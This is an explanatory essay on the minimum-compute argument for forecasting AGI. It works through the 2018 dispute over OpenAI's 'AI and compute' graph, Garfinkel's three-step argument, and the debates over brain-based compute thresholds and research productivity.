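# Is enough computing power for human-level learning sufficient for AGI? The minimum-compute argument

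## The 2018 dispute and the three-step argument

The minimum-compute argument is a method of forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do most human cognitive work at least as well as humans. A forecaster estimates the least computing power ("compute") that could match human learning, predicts when AI developers will have that much, and argues that AGI would follow soon after. The version examined here comes from a 2018 dispute over how to read one graph.

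OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, published the graph in May of that year. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) tracked the compute behind well-known AI systems and reported that the largest training runs had doubled in size every 3.4 months since 2012. From AlexNet, a 2012 program that learned to sort photographs into categories, to AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 program with which the company DeepMind mastered the board game Go, the increase came to more than 300,000 times. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computer chips double in capability about every two years, would have given a factor of 7 over the same period. (OpenAI first published a 3.5-month doubling and set it against an 18-month Moore's law, which gives a factor of 12. That wording survives in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), and people who took part in the dispute often quote the older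 figures.)

### What the graph counts

The systems on the graph are mostly neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. A training run sets those numbers. The computer feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this millions of times or more. Running the trained network on new inputs is called inference. A single use takes a tiny fraction of the compute that training took, but a popular product runs the network over and over, and OpenAI noted in 2018 that most neural-network compute already went to inference. The graph excludes inference, and each point shows the compute used to train one model.

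FLOP is a total count of arithmetic operations, where one addition or multiplication is one operation, while FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations per second. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes the difference as one between a stock and a flow, like the water in a tank and the water coming through the pipe. OpenAI's unit, the petaflop/s-day, is a stock despite its name. It equals 10^15 operations per second for the 86,400 seconds of a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. A slow computer can reach any total if it runs long enough. A brain also has both a working rate and a total built up over a childhood, and estimates of human-level compute easily go wrong when someone compares one with the other.

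OpenAI's estimate for AlexNet shows how the method works. The network went through 1.2 million training images 90 times, and each pass over an image took about 0.75 billion paired multiplications and additions. Each pair counts as two operations, so the total is doubled. It is then tripled, because working out the parameter changes takes about twice as much computation as producing the output. The result is roughly 5 × 10^17 FLOP, or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI then checked this figure against the hardware. Two graphics chips ran for five to six days, which comes to 0.0058 petaflop/s-days if they ran at an assumed third of their rated speed. Agreement this close was partly luck, since OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three.

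Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, puts AlphaGo Zero's training compute at 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The two systems differ by about five and a half orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so an error of two or three times in either figure hardly matters. Training runs have kept growing since. The largest probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report as summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

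A total in FLOP doesn't measure what the operations accomplish, which depends partly on the data and partly on the algorithm. The algorithm is the procedure the machine carries out, including how the network's parts connect, what error it minimizes and how it changes its parameters. Two algorithms can use the same compute and produce very different abilities. OpenAI named compute, data and algorithms as inputs, and graphed compute because it is the only one that is easy to count. In an appendix, it listed important results that had needed little compute. One was the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which was introduced in a 2017 paper. Training it took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about 20,000 times less than AlphaGo Zero.

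### Brockman's hopeful reading

OpenAI cautiously concluded from the graph that, as long as the trend lasted, people should prepare for "systems far outside today's capabilities". Greg Brockman, its cofounder and chief technology officer, went further a month later before two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives. Under the heading "Why AGI could be developed sooner than commonly expected", *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman* argued that AI depends on algorithms, data and compute, and that two of the three were ceasing to limit progress. Compute was growing at the rate shown on the graph. Data mattered less as a separate limit because systems could learn from unlabelled text or generate their own data by simulation, as OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 did by playing 180 years of games against itself every day. Brockman expected compute to increase substantially each year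 for at least five more years, and breakthroughs to continue at the same pace or faster.

Brockman said nobody yet knew whether the coming "tsunami of compute", together with near-term improvements in algorithms, would be enough for AGI, and he thought it unwise to be very confident either way. In an interview from the same week, VentureBeat's *OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman on the transformative potential of artificial general intelligence* (2018), he compared the growth in compute to a smartphone battery going from lasting one day to lasting 800 years. He also admitted that OpenAI's results so far came from simple ideas, and that he could not tell whether those ideas would go further or break down.

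So Brockman's claim was a fairly modest one about plausibility, but it leaves two gaps. If compute and data stop being the bottleneck, algorithms remain, and a graph of compute doesn't measure progress in algorithms. The graph also doesn't show how much compute AGI would require, so a reader can't judge how much closer a 300,000-fold increase brings us to AGI.

### Garfinkel's reply

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, thought the same data supported the opposite conclusion at least as well. In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Garfinkel (2018) argued that if people had been underestimating how fast compute was growing, they had been overestimating how much each increase contributed, since the visible progress in AI was the same as before. He argued that they had also been overestimating how long the growth could last, citing Carey's calculation that spending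 on the largest experiments would hit economic limits within 3.5 to 10 years. If compute was a main driver of progress, as OpenAI held, these two points suggested that progress would slow fairly soon, with the field still disappointingly far short of its goal.

Garfinkel called this "something like the default" interpretation. When research spending soars in other sciences, he pointed out, observers nearly always take it as a bad sign for future progress, and anyone who wants to treat AI differently owes a clear reason. He allowed that such reasons might exist. In a footnote he sketched one, and that footnote is the source of the three-step argument. It starts from attempts to estimate the minimum compute needed for a system with the same functionality as the human brain. The arguer would then have to

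- (a) estimate that minimum, using evidence unrelated to the present rate of return on compute;
- (b) predict that this much compute will become available before the growth trends hit their wall;
- (c) argue that developers who had this much compute would need little else in order to train, and quickly, systems able to do "a large portion of the things humans can do".

The condition in (a) protects the argument from the gloomy reading, because an estimate based on AI's recent gains per unit of compute would become more pessimistic whenever compute growth was revised upward.

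If all three parts hold, OpenAI's graph does support hopes for AGI sooner, because the threshold is fixed and faster growth reaches it earlier. If the threshold is 1,000 times the compute of the largest training run of the day, reaching it takes about ten doublings. That would take twenty years at one doubling every two years, but under three at OpenAI's rate of one every 3.4 months. Growth has since slowed, and the November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the training compute of frontier language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020, which would make the wait a little over four years. Garfinkel gave a milder example, in which the threshold is reached in five years instead of the expected ten.

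He thought it "very difficult" to construct an argument in which all three parts are compelling enough. Even for someone who accepted all three, he thought the graph should change the date at which they expect AGI, if it is coming soon at all, but should do little on its own to raise the probability that AGI is near. The graph also covers only the best-funded projects, so someone who thinks progress depends on the compute a typical good researcher can get would learn little from it.

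### How much the definition of AGI matters

Part (c) ends in a description of what the systems can do, and forecasts are very sensitive to how this is described. OpenAI's definition, which Brockman read out to Congress, was "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses a similar definition, under which a system must do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. The report also lists several alternatives. Under one, a system must match or beat the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Another requires the versatility of a well-educated adult and measures it as a percentage, with GPT-4 scoring 27% and GPT-5 scoring 57%. A third requires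 a system to cause economic change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

The RAND report gives an example of how much such choices can change a forecast date. In one survey of AI researchers, the median year for "high-level machine intelligence" was 2047, while the median for "full automation of labor" was 2116, 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date partly to a stricter standard, which requires AI to be deployed across the economy as well as capable. The survey's wording does not support this explanation. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked one group when unaided machines could accomplish every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and another when machines could do so for every *occupation*. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Since an occupation is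 roughly a set of tasks, the two answers should be close, and the survey team say they do not know why they aren't. Some respondents may have ignored the instruction, or pictured physical work in one case and not in the other.

The answers also depended on how the question was worded. Respondents who had to give a year for a fixed probability put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who had to give a probability for a fixed year put it 34 years away. The survey is from autumn 2023 and its dates are now stale, but the gap still shows that a forecast can shift by more than a decade without any change in beliefs about chips and algorithms.

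Agreeing on the facts doesn't settle the matter either. In 2023 a research team claimed to see "sparks" of general intelligence in an early frontier model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the dispute that followed was mostly about whether the model's abilities counted as general intelligence, rather than what those abilities were. Defining AGI by its inputs, so that any system trained with more than some number of FLOP qualifies, would avoid this dispute but make part (c) true by definition. Sarma and colleagues reject input thresholds as a core measure because the same input can produce quite different capabilities.

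Garfinkel's wording in (c), "a large portion of the things humans can do", is looser than any of these definitions, because it means less than most cognitive work and much less than every task. A system that wrote software and legal briefs well but could not run a long project, or learn an unfamiliar job in a week, might satisfy (c) and still fall short of AGI as defined above. This makes (c) easier to defend. It also gives the argument some margin for error, because the compute in (a) is meant to cover everything a brain does, while (c) requires it to deliver only a large part. But anyone who wants to conclude that AGI is near, and not just that very capable systems are, needs a further argument to get from (c) to AGI.

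The three parts are also hard to defend together because they depend on the same estimate of how much compute is needed. Part (a) is the estimate, (b) is a claim about when developers will reach it, and (c) is a claim about what follows when they do. If the estimate is low, (b) is easy to defend, since developers will get there soon or already have, but (c) is harder, because only a very efficient algorithm could turn so little compute into human-level ability. If the estimate is high, (c) is more plausible because there is room for wasteful methods, but (b) is weaker because growth may end before developers reach it. Garfinkel did not explain why he found the combination so hard, but this tension is a plausible reason. The combination is also less likely to be right than any single part. A reader who gives (a) a 70 percent chance of being right, (b) 70 percent if (a) holds, and (c) 70 percent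 if both hold should give the whole argument about 34 percent.

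## What "necessary", "sufficient" and "minimum" mean for a compute threshold

Step (a) calls for an estimate of the minimum compute needed to reproduce what a human brain does. "Minimum" can mean either the least compute with which today's researchers could build AGI, or the least with which someone who knew everything about algorithms could build it. The two figures could differ by many orders of magnitude, and a small model helps to keep them separate.

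### Available compute, required compute and the true minimum

Let C(t) be the compute developers have at time t, A(t) what researchers know at that time about building intelligent machines, and R(A) the compute needed to build AGI with knowledge A. AGI becomes possible when C(t) first reaches R(A(t)). C and R must be in the same unit, either total FLOP for training a system or FLOP/s for running one.

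C has risen for decades. R can only fall, because people who discover a better method still have the old one. It can't fall below the true minimum, M, the lowest value R could take under any algorithm, known or unknown. R may also be infinite. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), a blog review of the dispute over brain-based forecasts, reprints a discussion in which Vanessa Kosoy asked whether chatbots like Eliza, a 1960s program that answered with canned phrases, could compete with GPT-3 at any scale. Presumably they couldn't, and someone who knew only that method could not reach AGI by buying more chips. Mark Xu replied that each algorithm has a range within which extra compute helps, and that returns diminish steeply beyond it.

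Suppose B is an amount of compute that is enough to do everything a brain does. Human brains exist, so at least one algorithm reaches human-level ability with compute B, and M is at most B. But compute B isn't necessary for AGI, since a better algorithm than the brain's might need a thousandth as much. It isn't sufficient either, because nobody knows the brain's algorithm, and R for known algorithms may be far above B.

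Even the claim that M is at most B could be wrong, because an estimate of B that leaves out something important that neurons do might be lower than M. If B is a total for a whole childhood, it also leaves out the evolutionary process that produced the newborn brain. That omission is legitimate for M, which counts only the compute needed to run the best algorithm, but researchers would still have to find that algorithm.

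So when C passes B, developers have at least M, and a shortage of hardware no longer rules out AGI. Anything they still lack is knowledge or data to learn from. This conclusion is useful, but much weaker than what a forecaster wants.

### One threshold, two dates

An example with invented numbers shows how little we can conclude from B and C alone. Suppose B is 10^24 FLOP, and C starts at 10^22 FLOP and grows tenfold every two years, reaching B in year 4. In the slow case, researchers initially need 10^31 FLOP and learn enough to cut this tenfold every four years. In the fast case, they initially need 10^25 FLOP and cut this tenfold every year.

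| Year | Available compute (C) | Required compute, slow case | Required compute, fast case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^22 | 10^31 | 10^25 |
| 2 | 10^23 | 3 × 10^30 | 10^23: AGI possible |
| 4 (C passes B) | 10^24 | 10^30 | |
| 12 | 10^28 | 10^28: AGI possible | |

In the fast case, AGI becomes possible two years before the crossing, with a tenth of B. In the slow case, it becomes possible eight years after the crossing, with 10,000 times B. If money or power had run out in year 8 of the slow case and held C at 10^26, researchers would have had to wait until year 20 for R to fall to that level.

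A forecaster who knew B and C exactly still could not tell which case they were in, so adding error bars to B doesn't help. If B is ten times higher than estimated, C reaches it two years later, but the date of AGI doesn't change. A tenfold error in R does change that date, by 16 months in the slow case, where the gap between C and R closes by three quarters of an order of magnitude a year.

### Yudkowsky's three factors

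Something like the slow case has already happened. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by about 2010. He estimated, based on what the retina does, that a brain performs about 10^13 operations per second, and used hardware trends to project when supercomputers would match it. They reached that speed in 2008, slightly early, but AGI did not follow.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), an early and influential writer on the dangers of advanced AI, took this as the model for a family of failed forecasts in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argues that the date of AGI depends on three factors. The first is the availability of computing power (C), which people can graph. The second is the growth of knowledge about cognition and algorithms (A), which is much harder to graph. The third is the function that gives the computing power needed at each level of knowledge (R), "and about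 this we know almost nothing". AGI arrives when the falling line for hardware required meets the rising line for hardware available, and Moravec had drawn only the rising line. In the essay's imaginary dialogue, the Moravec character argues that even two tenfold errors in the same direction would shift the forecast by only about seven years. That is a fair error analysis for the date when C passes B, but, as in the invented example, it has no bearing on R.

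Yudkowsky is nevertheless very confident that M lies below B. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain must use vast numbers of neurons in parallel to do what a chip could do in a long series of fast steps. A fast serial machine can imitate a parallel one by doing the operations in turn, but a parallel machine often can't imitate a fast serial one, because each step needs the result of the one before. Synapses are also noisy, and exact arithmetic takes more synapses than transistors. Yudkowsky adds that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit allows.

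The thermodynamic figure is the weakest of these reasons. It concerns energy per operation, and a brain at the physical limit could still run a wasteful algorithm. The figure is also disputed. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* argues that cells are close to the best possible thermodynamic efficiency. The serial argument does bear on M and seems sound in principle, though modern AI chips also get most of their speed by working in parallel.

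The model can clear up a difficulty that Yudkowsky runs into partway through the dialogue. His opponent at that point is a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation whose researcher Ajeya Cotra had written a brain-based forecast in 2020. Cotra's report tried to estimate something closer to R, the compute needed to train a brain-sized neural network with methods like those of 2020. The spokesman asks whether such a figure is at least a soft upper bound. Yudkowsky answers that this assumes the method can work at all, and guesses that a scaled-up GPT would level off at about the ability he imagined GPT-4 would have. The spokesman then points out that an estimate can't be predictably too high and also fail as an upper bound. Yudkowsky admits "some justice" in this and falls back on two separate claims, that such estimates give very little information about timing and that he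 happens to expect AGI sooner than they imply.

He conceded more than he had to, because the same estimate can be too high for M, which depends on what is possible, and too low for R, which depends on what people know how to do. The estimate is an upper bound on R only if the method behind it would produce AGI. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, thought that something not too far from the GPT design probably would. He defended the bound on the ground that once one route to AGI is affordable, somebody will probably have taken either that route or a cheaper one. Yudkowsky's guess that GPT would level off has held up poorly, since GPT-5 scored about twice as high as GPT-4 on the scale in the RAND report. But later models also use training methods that the 2020 systems lacked, so they are not a clean test of the design he had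 in mind.

### Is compute any better than watts?

Yudkowsky's best-known objection compares compute to electrical power. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer. That prediction looks silly because people know how differently bodies and chips use energy. They know much less about how brains use computation, and nothing about how the first AGI will use it, but Yudkowsky argues that this ignorance doesn't make the compute comparison valid, because "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock". If matching the brain's use of a resource were a good basis for a forecast, power should work as well as compute.

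This is right as a point of logic. Equal inputs give equal outputs only if the two processes use the input in a similar way. Astral Codex Ten makes a version of this point with a Victorian scientist who sees that the moon travels through space and predicts that ships will too once they are as big as the moon.

But watts are further removed from ability than compute is. Power helps an AI system only by letting its chips perform operations, so a threshold in watts depends on the quality of both the chips and the algorithms, while a threshold in FLOP depends only on the algorithms. We also know how compute contributes to learning. Each training example takes a certain number of operations, so a developer with more compute can train a larger network or use more examples, and over a wide range both improve the network.

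Karnofsky answered the analogy by listing what the world would have to look like before a forecast based on power interested him:

- there is a reasonable measure of the power that does useful computation, leaving out waste;
- AI performance improves systematically as this power rises;
- AI systems are just now coming within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's consumption, and just now starting to succeed at tasks like vision and speech recognition;
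- they had insect-like abilities at about the time they used insect-like amounts of power;
- no better measure with similar properties is available.

He thinks compute is the better measure. He also sees more reason to expect human scientists to come close to the brain in their use of computation than of energy.

Most of these conditions show only that compute matters. A developer may know how much each tenfold increase in compute improves a system without knowing whether it will reach human level at B or at a million times B. The insect condition addresses this question because it would directly compare the compute of machines and animals of similar ability, but the evidence for it is weak. Cotra judged that a program DeepMind had built for the video game StarCraft used about as much compute as a honeybee and was about equally impressive. Astral Codex Ten replied, "Impressive at what?" A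 network with fewer than 50 million parameters can probably beat any human at chess, while a honeybee has something like a billion synapses and can't play. Yudkowsky notes that supercomputers didn't match the agility and vision of spiders when their raw speed suggested they should. The ratio between a machine's compute and an animal's seems to vary enormously from task to task.

Yudkowsky also argues that learning almost any detail of how brains or AGIs compute would make the comparison look worse, so people should discount it in advance. In a 2021 discussion with him, the AI researcher Richard Ngo replied with a case where details had the opposite effect. Ngo had once found it fairly convincing that AI would take off suddenly because humans had, but he became less convinced after looking into how humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees. Yudkowsky said he had specific ideas about how AGI would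 work, but that publishing a correct theory would be a disservice to the world. Without those details, readers have to take his argument on trust.

The analogy therefore shows that a machine with a brain's compute won't necessarily have a brain's abilities. B is still a better guide than 20 watts, but how much better depends on the ratio of R to B, which nobody has measured.

### What a lower bound would take

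A forecaster who wants to rule out AGI before some date needs a lower bound on M, which requires proving that no algorithm could produce AGI with less than a given amount of compute. The proof has to cover algorithms nobody has thought of, so a lower bound is much harder to establish than an upper bound.

An online argument about the 286, an Intel chip from 1982, shows how such attempts go wrong. Yudkowsky had said that a superintelligence could probably run a human-equivalent mind on one. A sceptic replied that a 286 would be too slow even to catch a ball. A camera image of 320 by 240 pixels has 76,800 pixels, and a simple filter performs nine multiplications and nine additions on each. At 12.5 MHz, the chip would need 1.1 seconds per image, and the ball would land before it finished. An engineer who had written such software answered that the program doesn't have to filter the whole image.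 It can look at one pixel in sixteen to find the player, then search only that part of later images. The sceptic had calculated the time one algorithm needs, but a lower bound has to hold for every algorithm. The chip's memory is a firmer limit. A 286 can address only 16 megabytes, so it could not run a human-level mind if that takes more stored knowledge than 16 megabytes can hold, however well it was programmed.

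Physics puts an upper limit on what the brain can be doing, but this doesn't establish the minimum computing power a mind needs. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, so a 20-watt brain can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

Some researchers claim to have proved, using complexity theory (the study of how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size), that learning from examples cannot produce human-like AI. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) describes and disputes this result, the "Ingenia Theorem". The theorem concerns a learner that receives situations paired with behaviours and must find a program, no longer than a set length, that picks an acceptable behaviour at least slightly more often than chance. According to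 the theorem, this is intractable, meaning roughly that the computation required grows unmanageably as the situations get larger. Even a sound proof would not give a number of FLOP, because it would describe what happens as situations grow without limit, and humans deal with situations of limited size. The problem as stated also allows examples from any source, however scrambled, while human behaviour is full of regularities that a learner can exploit.

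Learning theory gives a lower bound on M, but it is too low to be useful. A learner must take in at least as much information as it ends up with, minus what it had at the start. If an adult's learned knowledge came to 100 gigabytes, or about 10^12 bits, reading each bit once would take about 10^12 operations. OpenAI's figure for training AlexNet in 2012 is half a million times larger. Past failures on smaller computers don't provide a useful bound either, because they show only that R was above C in those years. No one has a lower bound on M that is close to the compute developers use today.

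### A 1995 home computer and a gaming card

Without a useful lower bound, guesses about M can go very low. Yudkowsky imagines a "Textbook from the Future" that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995, which performed perhaps 10^8 operations per second. Elsewhere he has said he wouldn't be surprised if human ingenuity could reduce the requirement to about that level, but no further, after something like a hundred or a thousand years. He gave no calculation for either remark.

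Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works from neuroscience, expects in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that a new kind of algorithm, modelled on the brain's, will need about one consumer gaming card to run an AGI at human speed. In 2023 he gave a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC of the day, whose graphics card performs about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, would be enough once people had spent a few years improving a working algorithm. He started from the brain and took 10^14 FLOP/s as a very conservative ceiling. The largest saving he allowed for comes from not simulating neurons. Simulating a brain neuron by neuron is like multiplying two numbers on a laptop by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator, when the laptop could multiply them directly. He doubted that engineers would find a much better design than the brain's. His biggest worry about the estimate was that they might miss some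 principle that saves the brain many orders of magnitude of computation, and have to make up for it with brute force.

The gaming card is nearly a million times faster than the 1995 computer, but the two guesses don't conflict. Yudkowsky's guess is about M, or the value of R after centuries of research, while Byrnes's is about R a few years after a particular discovery.

By 2025 Byrnes was making the bolder claim that the same card could also train such a system from scratch, with a thousandth of the compute used to train large language models in 2022. He takes GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP as the reference, so a thousandth is 2 × 10^22 FLOP. That would take more than seven years on a card doing 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, or under eight months at 10^15 FLOP/s, which such cards can approach in lower-precision arithmetic. Byrnes says "many months" for a single card and expects researchers to use about ten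 data-centre chips. He offers the training-compute figure as a guess based on his views about what the brain computes, and *Foom & Doom 1* doesn't defend it.

If he is right, developers have had enough compute for years, since the largest training runs of 2025 used many thousands of times what he thinks is needed. The delay is then entirely due to A, and knowing when C passed the threshold is almost no help in predicting when AGI will arrive, which he put 5 to 25 years away. One reader objected that long before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody would use a weaker version of the method on a far bigger cluster to automate much of AI research. The model supports the general point, because with C so high, AGI becomes possible as soon as R falls to C, before it falls any further towards M. Very low estimates of M therefore matter less for when AGI arrives than for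 how many people could build it later.

### Near-sufficiency as a claim that can fail

Garfinkel's phrase "nearly sufficient" in step (c) makes the claim hard to refute, because a defender can always say that only a little more knowledge is missing. The claim becomes testable once the defender defines AGI and specifies a threshold in FLOP, a number of years and a probability, for example "After the first training run above 10^25 FLOP, there is a 70 percent chance of AGI within five years". In the model, this prediction comes true if R falls to C within five years of the crossing. In the slow case above, R takes longer than that.

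The number of years has to be small compared with the difference that the argument is meant to make. In Garfinkel's example the threshold comes five years early, which matters a lot if AGI follows within five years of the crossing, but hardly matters if "soon after" can mean thirty years. The threshold has to be fairly narrow for the same reason. At the growth rate that Epoch AI reports, an order of magnitude takes about 17 months, so C would need more than four years to get through a threshold that is uncertain by a factor of 1,000. Most of the five years could pass before everyone agreed that they had started.

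The higher the probability the defender gives, the more it counts against them if AGI doesn't arrive. Suppose the defender gives AGI a 70 percent chance and a critic gives it 20 percent over the same five years. If it doesn't arrive, the critic had given that outcome 80 percent and the defender 30 percent, so the odds shift towards the critic by a factor of about 2.7. If it does arrive, they shift towards the defender by a factor of 3.5. If the defender had said 95 percent and AGI didn't arrive, the odds would shift towards the critic by a factor of 16.

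## Why the threshold needs evidence of its own

Garfinkel's condition on step (a) rules out estimates based on how much AI currently improves with each increase in compute. OpenAI's graph gives a forecaster who relies on such an estimate no reason to expect AGI sooner.

### Progress as return times growth

If compute drives AI progress, the pace of progress is a product of two factors:

progress per year = progress per order of magnitude of compute × orders of magnitude per year

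By 2018 people already had a rough idea of the left-hand side, because they had watched programs go from sorting photographs to winning at Go. The graph showed only that the last factor was much larger than they had thought. Since the product hadn't changed, the return had to be proportionally smaller than they had assumed.

If the progress from 2012 to 2018 counts as one unit and AGI is three units further on, then AGI is 18 years away at an unchanged pace. Someone who thought compute had grown 12-fold in those six years, doubling about every 20 months, close to Moore's law, would conclude that 1.08 orders of magnitude produced one unit of progress and that AGI needs about 3.2 more. Someone who has seen the graph would conclude that the same unit took 5.48 orders of magnitude and that AGI needs 16.4 more, but would also estimate 18 years.

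| | Compute grew 12-fold | Compute grew 300,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Orders of magnitude in six years | 1.08 | 5.48 |
| Progress per order of magnitude | 0.93 units | 0.18 units |
| Orders needed for three more units | 3.2 | 16.4 |
| Wait for three more units | 18 years | 18 years |
| Wait for a fixed threshold 3.55 orders away | 20 years | 4 years |

The two forecasts agree only while growth lasts. Carey estimated that the price of compute falls tenfold every 4 to 12 years. Twelvefold growth in six years is a tenfold rise every five and a half years, and falling prices might account for most of that. Growth of 300,000-fold in the same period is a tenfold rise every 13 months, so most of it has to come from bigger budgets. Carey thought private companies could keep that up for about four more years, which would add about four orders of magnitude and cover about three quarters of a unit.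 The remaining 12 orders would have to come from falling prices, which would take 50 to 150 years, a timeline that fits Garfinkel's pessimistic reading.

This estimate is more pessimistic than necessary because it attributes all the progress to compute. If better algorithms had produced half of it, and continued to do so after budgets stopped growing, the remaining progress would take less than 30 years. Garfinkel assumed only that compute was one of the main drivers, which is consistent with algorithms contributing this much.

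The last row of the table uses a threshold from a different source, Carey's median estimate of the compute needed to simulate a human brain through 18 years of life. This is about 3,500 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero, or 3.55 orders of magnitude more. The estimate is based on neurons, so it doesn't depend on how fast AI companies have been buying chips. Faster growth in compute therefore shortens the wait from about 20 years to about 4.

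But the same graph makes step (c) harder to defend. At the return implied by 12-fold growth, 3.55 orders of magnitude more compute produce 3.3 units of progress, slightly more than AGI requires, so the brain estimate and the extrapolation would roughly agree. The return implied by 300,000-fold growth yields only 0.65 units. A forecaster who still expects AGI near the threshold has to explain why the next few orders of magnitude will produce so much more progress than the last few did, or why AGI is closer than it looks.

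### Drugs, transistors and corn

Garfinkel's remark that other sciences treat soaring inputs as a bad sign rests on two examples. One is Eroom's law, named by spelling "Moore" backwards. Scannell reports in *Eroom’s Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that the number of new drugs approved by the US regulator per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Approvals held at 20 to 30 a year for much of that time while spending climbed. Meanwhile, the tools of drug research improved enormously, and the cost of DNA sequencing fell even faster than the cost of computing.

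Scannell blames the decline partly on past success. Good drugs lose their patents and become cheap, so companies move on to diseases that earlier researchers failed to treat, such as advanced Alzheimer's. For those diseases they lack animal or laboratory tests that predict what will work in patients, and a test that predicts well is generally worth more than being able to screen a hundred times as many compounds. This is a reasonable warning about compute, since an input can get thousands of times cheaper without removing the main obstacle to progress. The decline stopped around 2010, when approvals began to rise, partly because companies turned to rare diseases with simple genetic causes. But *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a review of more than 80,000 clinical trials, concludes that a lasting turnaround "remains elusive".

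Garfinkel's other example uses the same equation as the one above, with researchers in place of compute. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) treats economic growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. It finds that in the United States since the 1930s, research effort rose by a factor of 23 and productivity fell by a factor of 41. Dividing by the larger effort accounts for a factor of 23 in that fall, and slower growth accounts for less than a factor of 2. If a historian discovered that effort had really risen 46-fold, the calculated fall in productivity would double to 82-fold, but economic growth would be unchanged. OpenAI's graph similarly raised the estimate of how much compute had grown without changing what AI had achieved.

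Their best-known case also shows that falling returns needn't stop progress. Doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s, yet density kept growing at about 35 percent a year for nearly half a century because the industry could afford to hire them. A 300,000-fold rise in six years is much harder to sustain than an 18-fold rise over four decades, which is why Garfinkel needed his second point, that the growth couldn't last, as well as his first.

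Machine learning seems to follow the pattern too. What's New Under the Sun, a newsletter about research on innovation, describes a 2020 study in which Tamay Besiroglu compared the number of researchers publishing in several branches of the field with progress on standard tests, including 56 measures for computer vision. Progress did not visibly speed up as the number of researchers grew. This supports the analogy, but it doesn't measure the return on compute, because he counted people rather than FLOP.

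Economists still disagree about how to interpret such figures. Clancy's *Are ideas getting harder to find?* gives the example of American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, research effort stayed roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year, which was 1.5 percent of the yield at the start and 1.0 percent at the end. Bloom and colleagues would count this as falling productivity, while their critics see the same effort producing the same gain each year. Corn yields can at least be measured in bushels, but AI ability has no agreed unit. Whether the return on compute is falling, and how many units away AGI is, therefore depend partly on the scale the forecaster chooses.

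A newer objection comes from Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026). In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, they followed the patents of US firms over 45 years and found that the average number of patents per unit of research input had risen, but that firms' growth, after allowing for their patents, had declined. If patents are a fair count of ideas, Bloom and colleagues were wrong to attribute the slowdown to ideas becoming harder to find. This makes little difference to a forecaster who cares about the final result, because additional research input still produces less growth than it used to.

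Biologists don't know of any sum of money that would be enough to cure Alzheimer's, but AI forecasters can use the brain as an example of enough computation for human-level learning, as long as they can estimate how much computation it performs without relying on the trend.

### Could capability be higher than it looked?

In a 2019 reply posted to two online forums, one writer accepted much of Garfinkel's reasoning but questioned one premise. The writer started from a rough formula, capability = compute × algorithms, where "algorithms" means how effectively a system turns compute into ability. Compute had turned out to be much larger than expected. Garfinkel responded by lowering the estimate of algorithms, while the writer's first instinct had been to raise the estimate of capability. The right adjustment depends on how precisely people can observe capability. If they know it only roughly,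 higher capability than they had estimated can account for part of the unexpected compute.

This can matter a good deal in the worked example. Suppose observers had undervalued the systems of 2018, and progress since 2012 had been 1.5 units rather than 1. AGI is then 2.5 units away instead of 3, and the pace has been a quarter of a unit a year instead of a sixth. The wait falls from 18 years to 10, and the increase in compute still needed falls from 16.4 orders of magnitude to about 9.

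Still, a large compute figure is a reason to think better of a system only for someone who already has a view about how good its algorithms are. A forecaster with no such view learns nothing about capability from the figure and has to attribute the whole surprise to the algorithms. The writer's view came from a comparison with brains. Going by the number of neurons in the cortex, AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, was at about the level of a blackbird, so its successors might become more impressive as they approached human scale. One reader answered that the comparison made AI look worse, because a blackbird copes with the real world without millions of practice games. The writer agreed that a blackbird would be preferable, but replied that its practice had happened through evolution. AlphaZero was superhuman at board games while the bird was subhuman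 but general, and without a common scale an observer can judge their capabilities only roughly. Even so, the 2019 post accepted that lowering the estimate of the algorithms was probably the right default, with some leeway for raising the estimate of capability.

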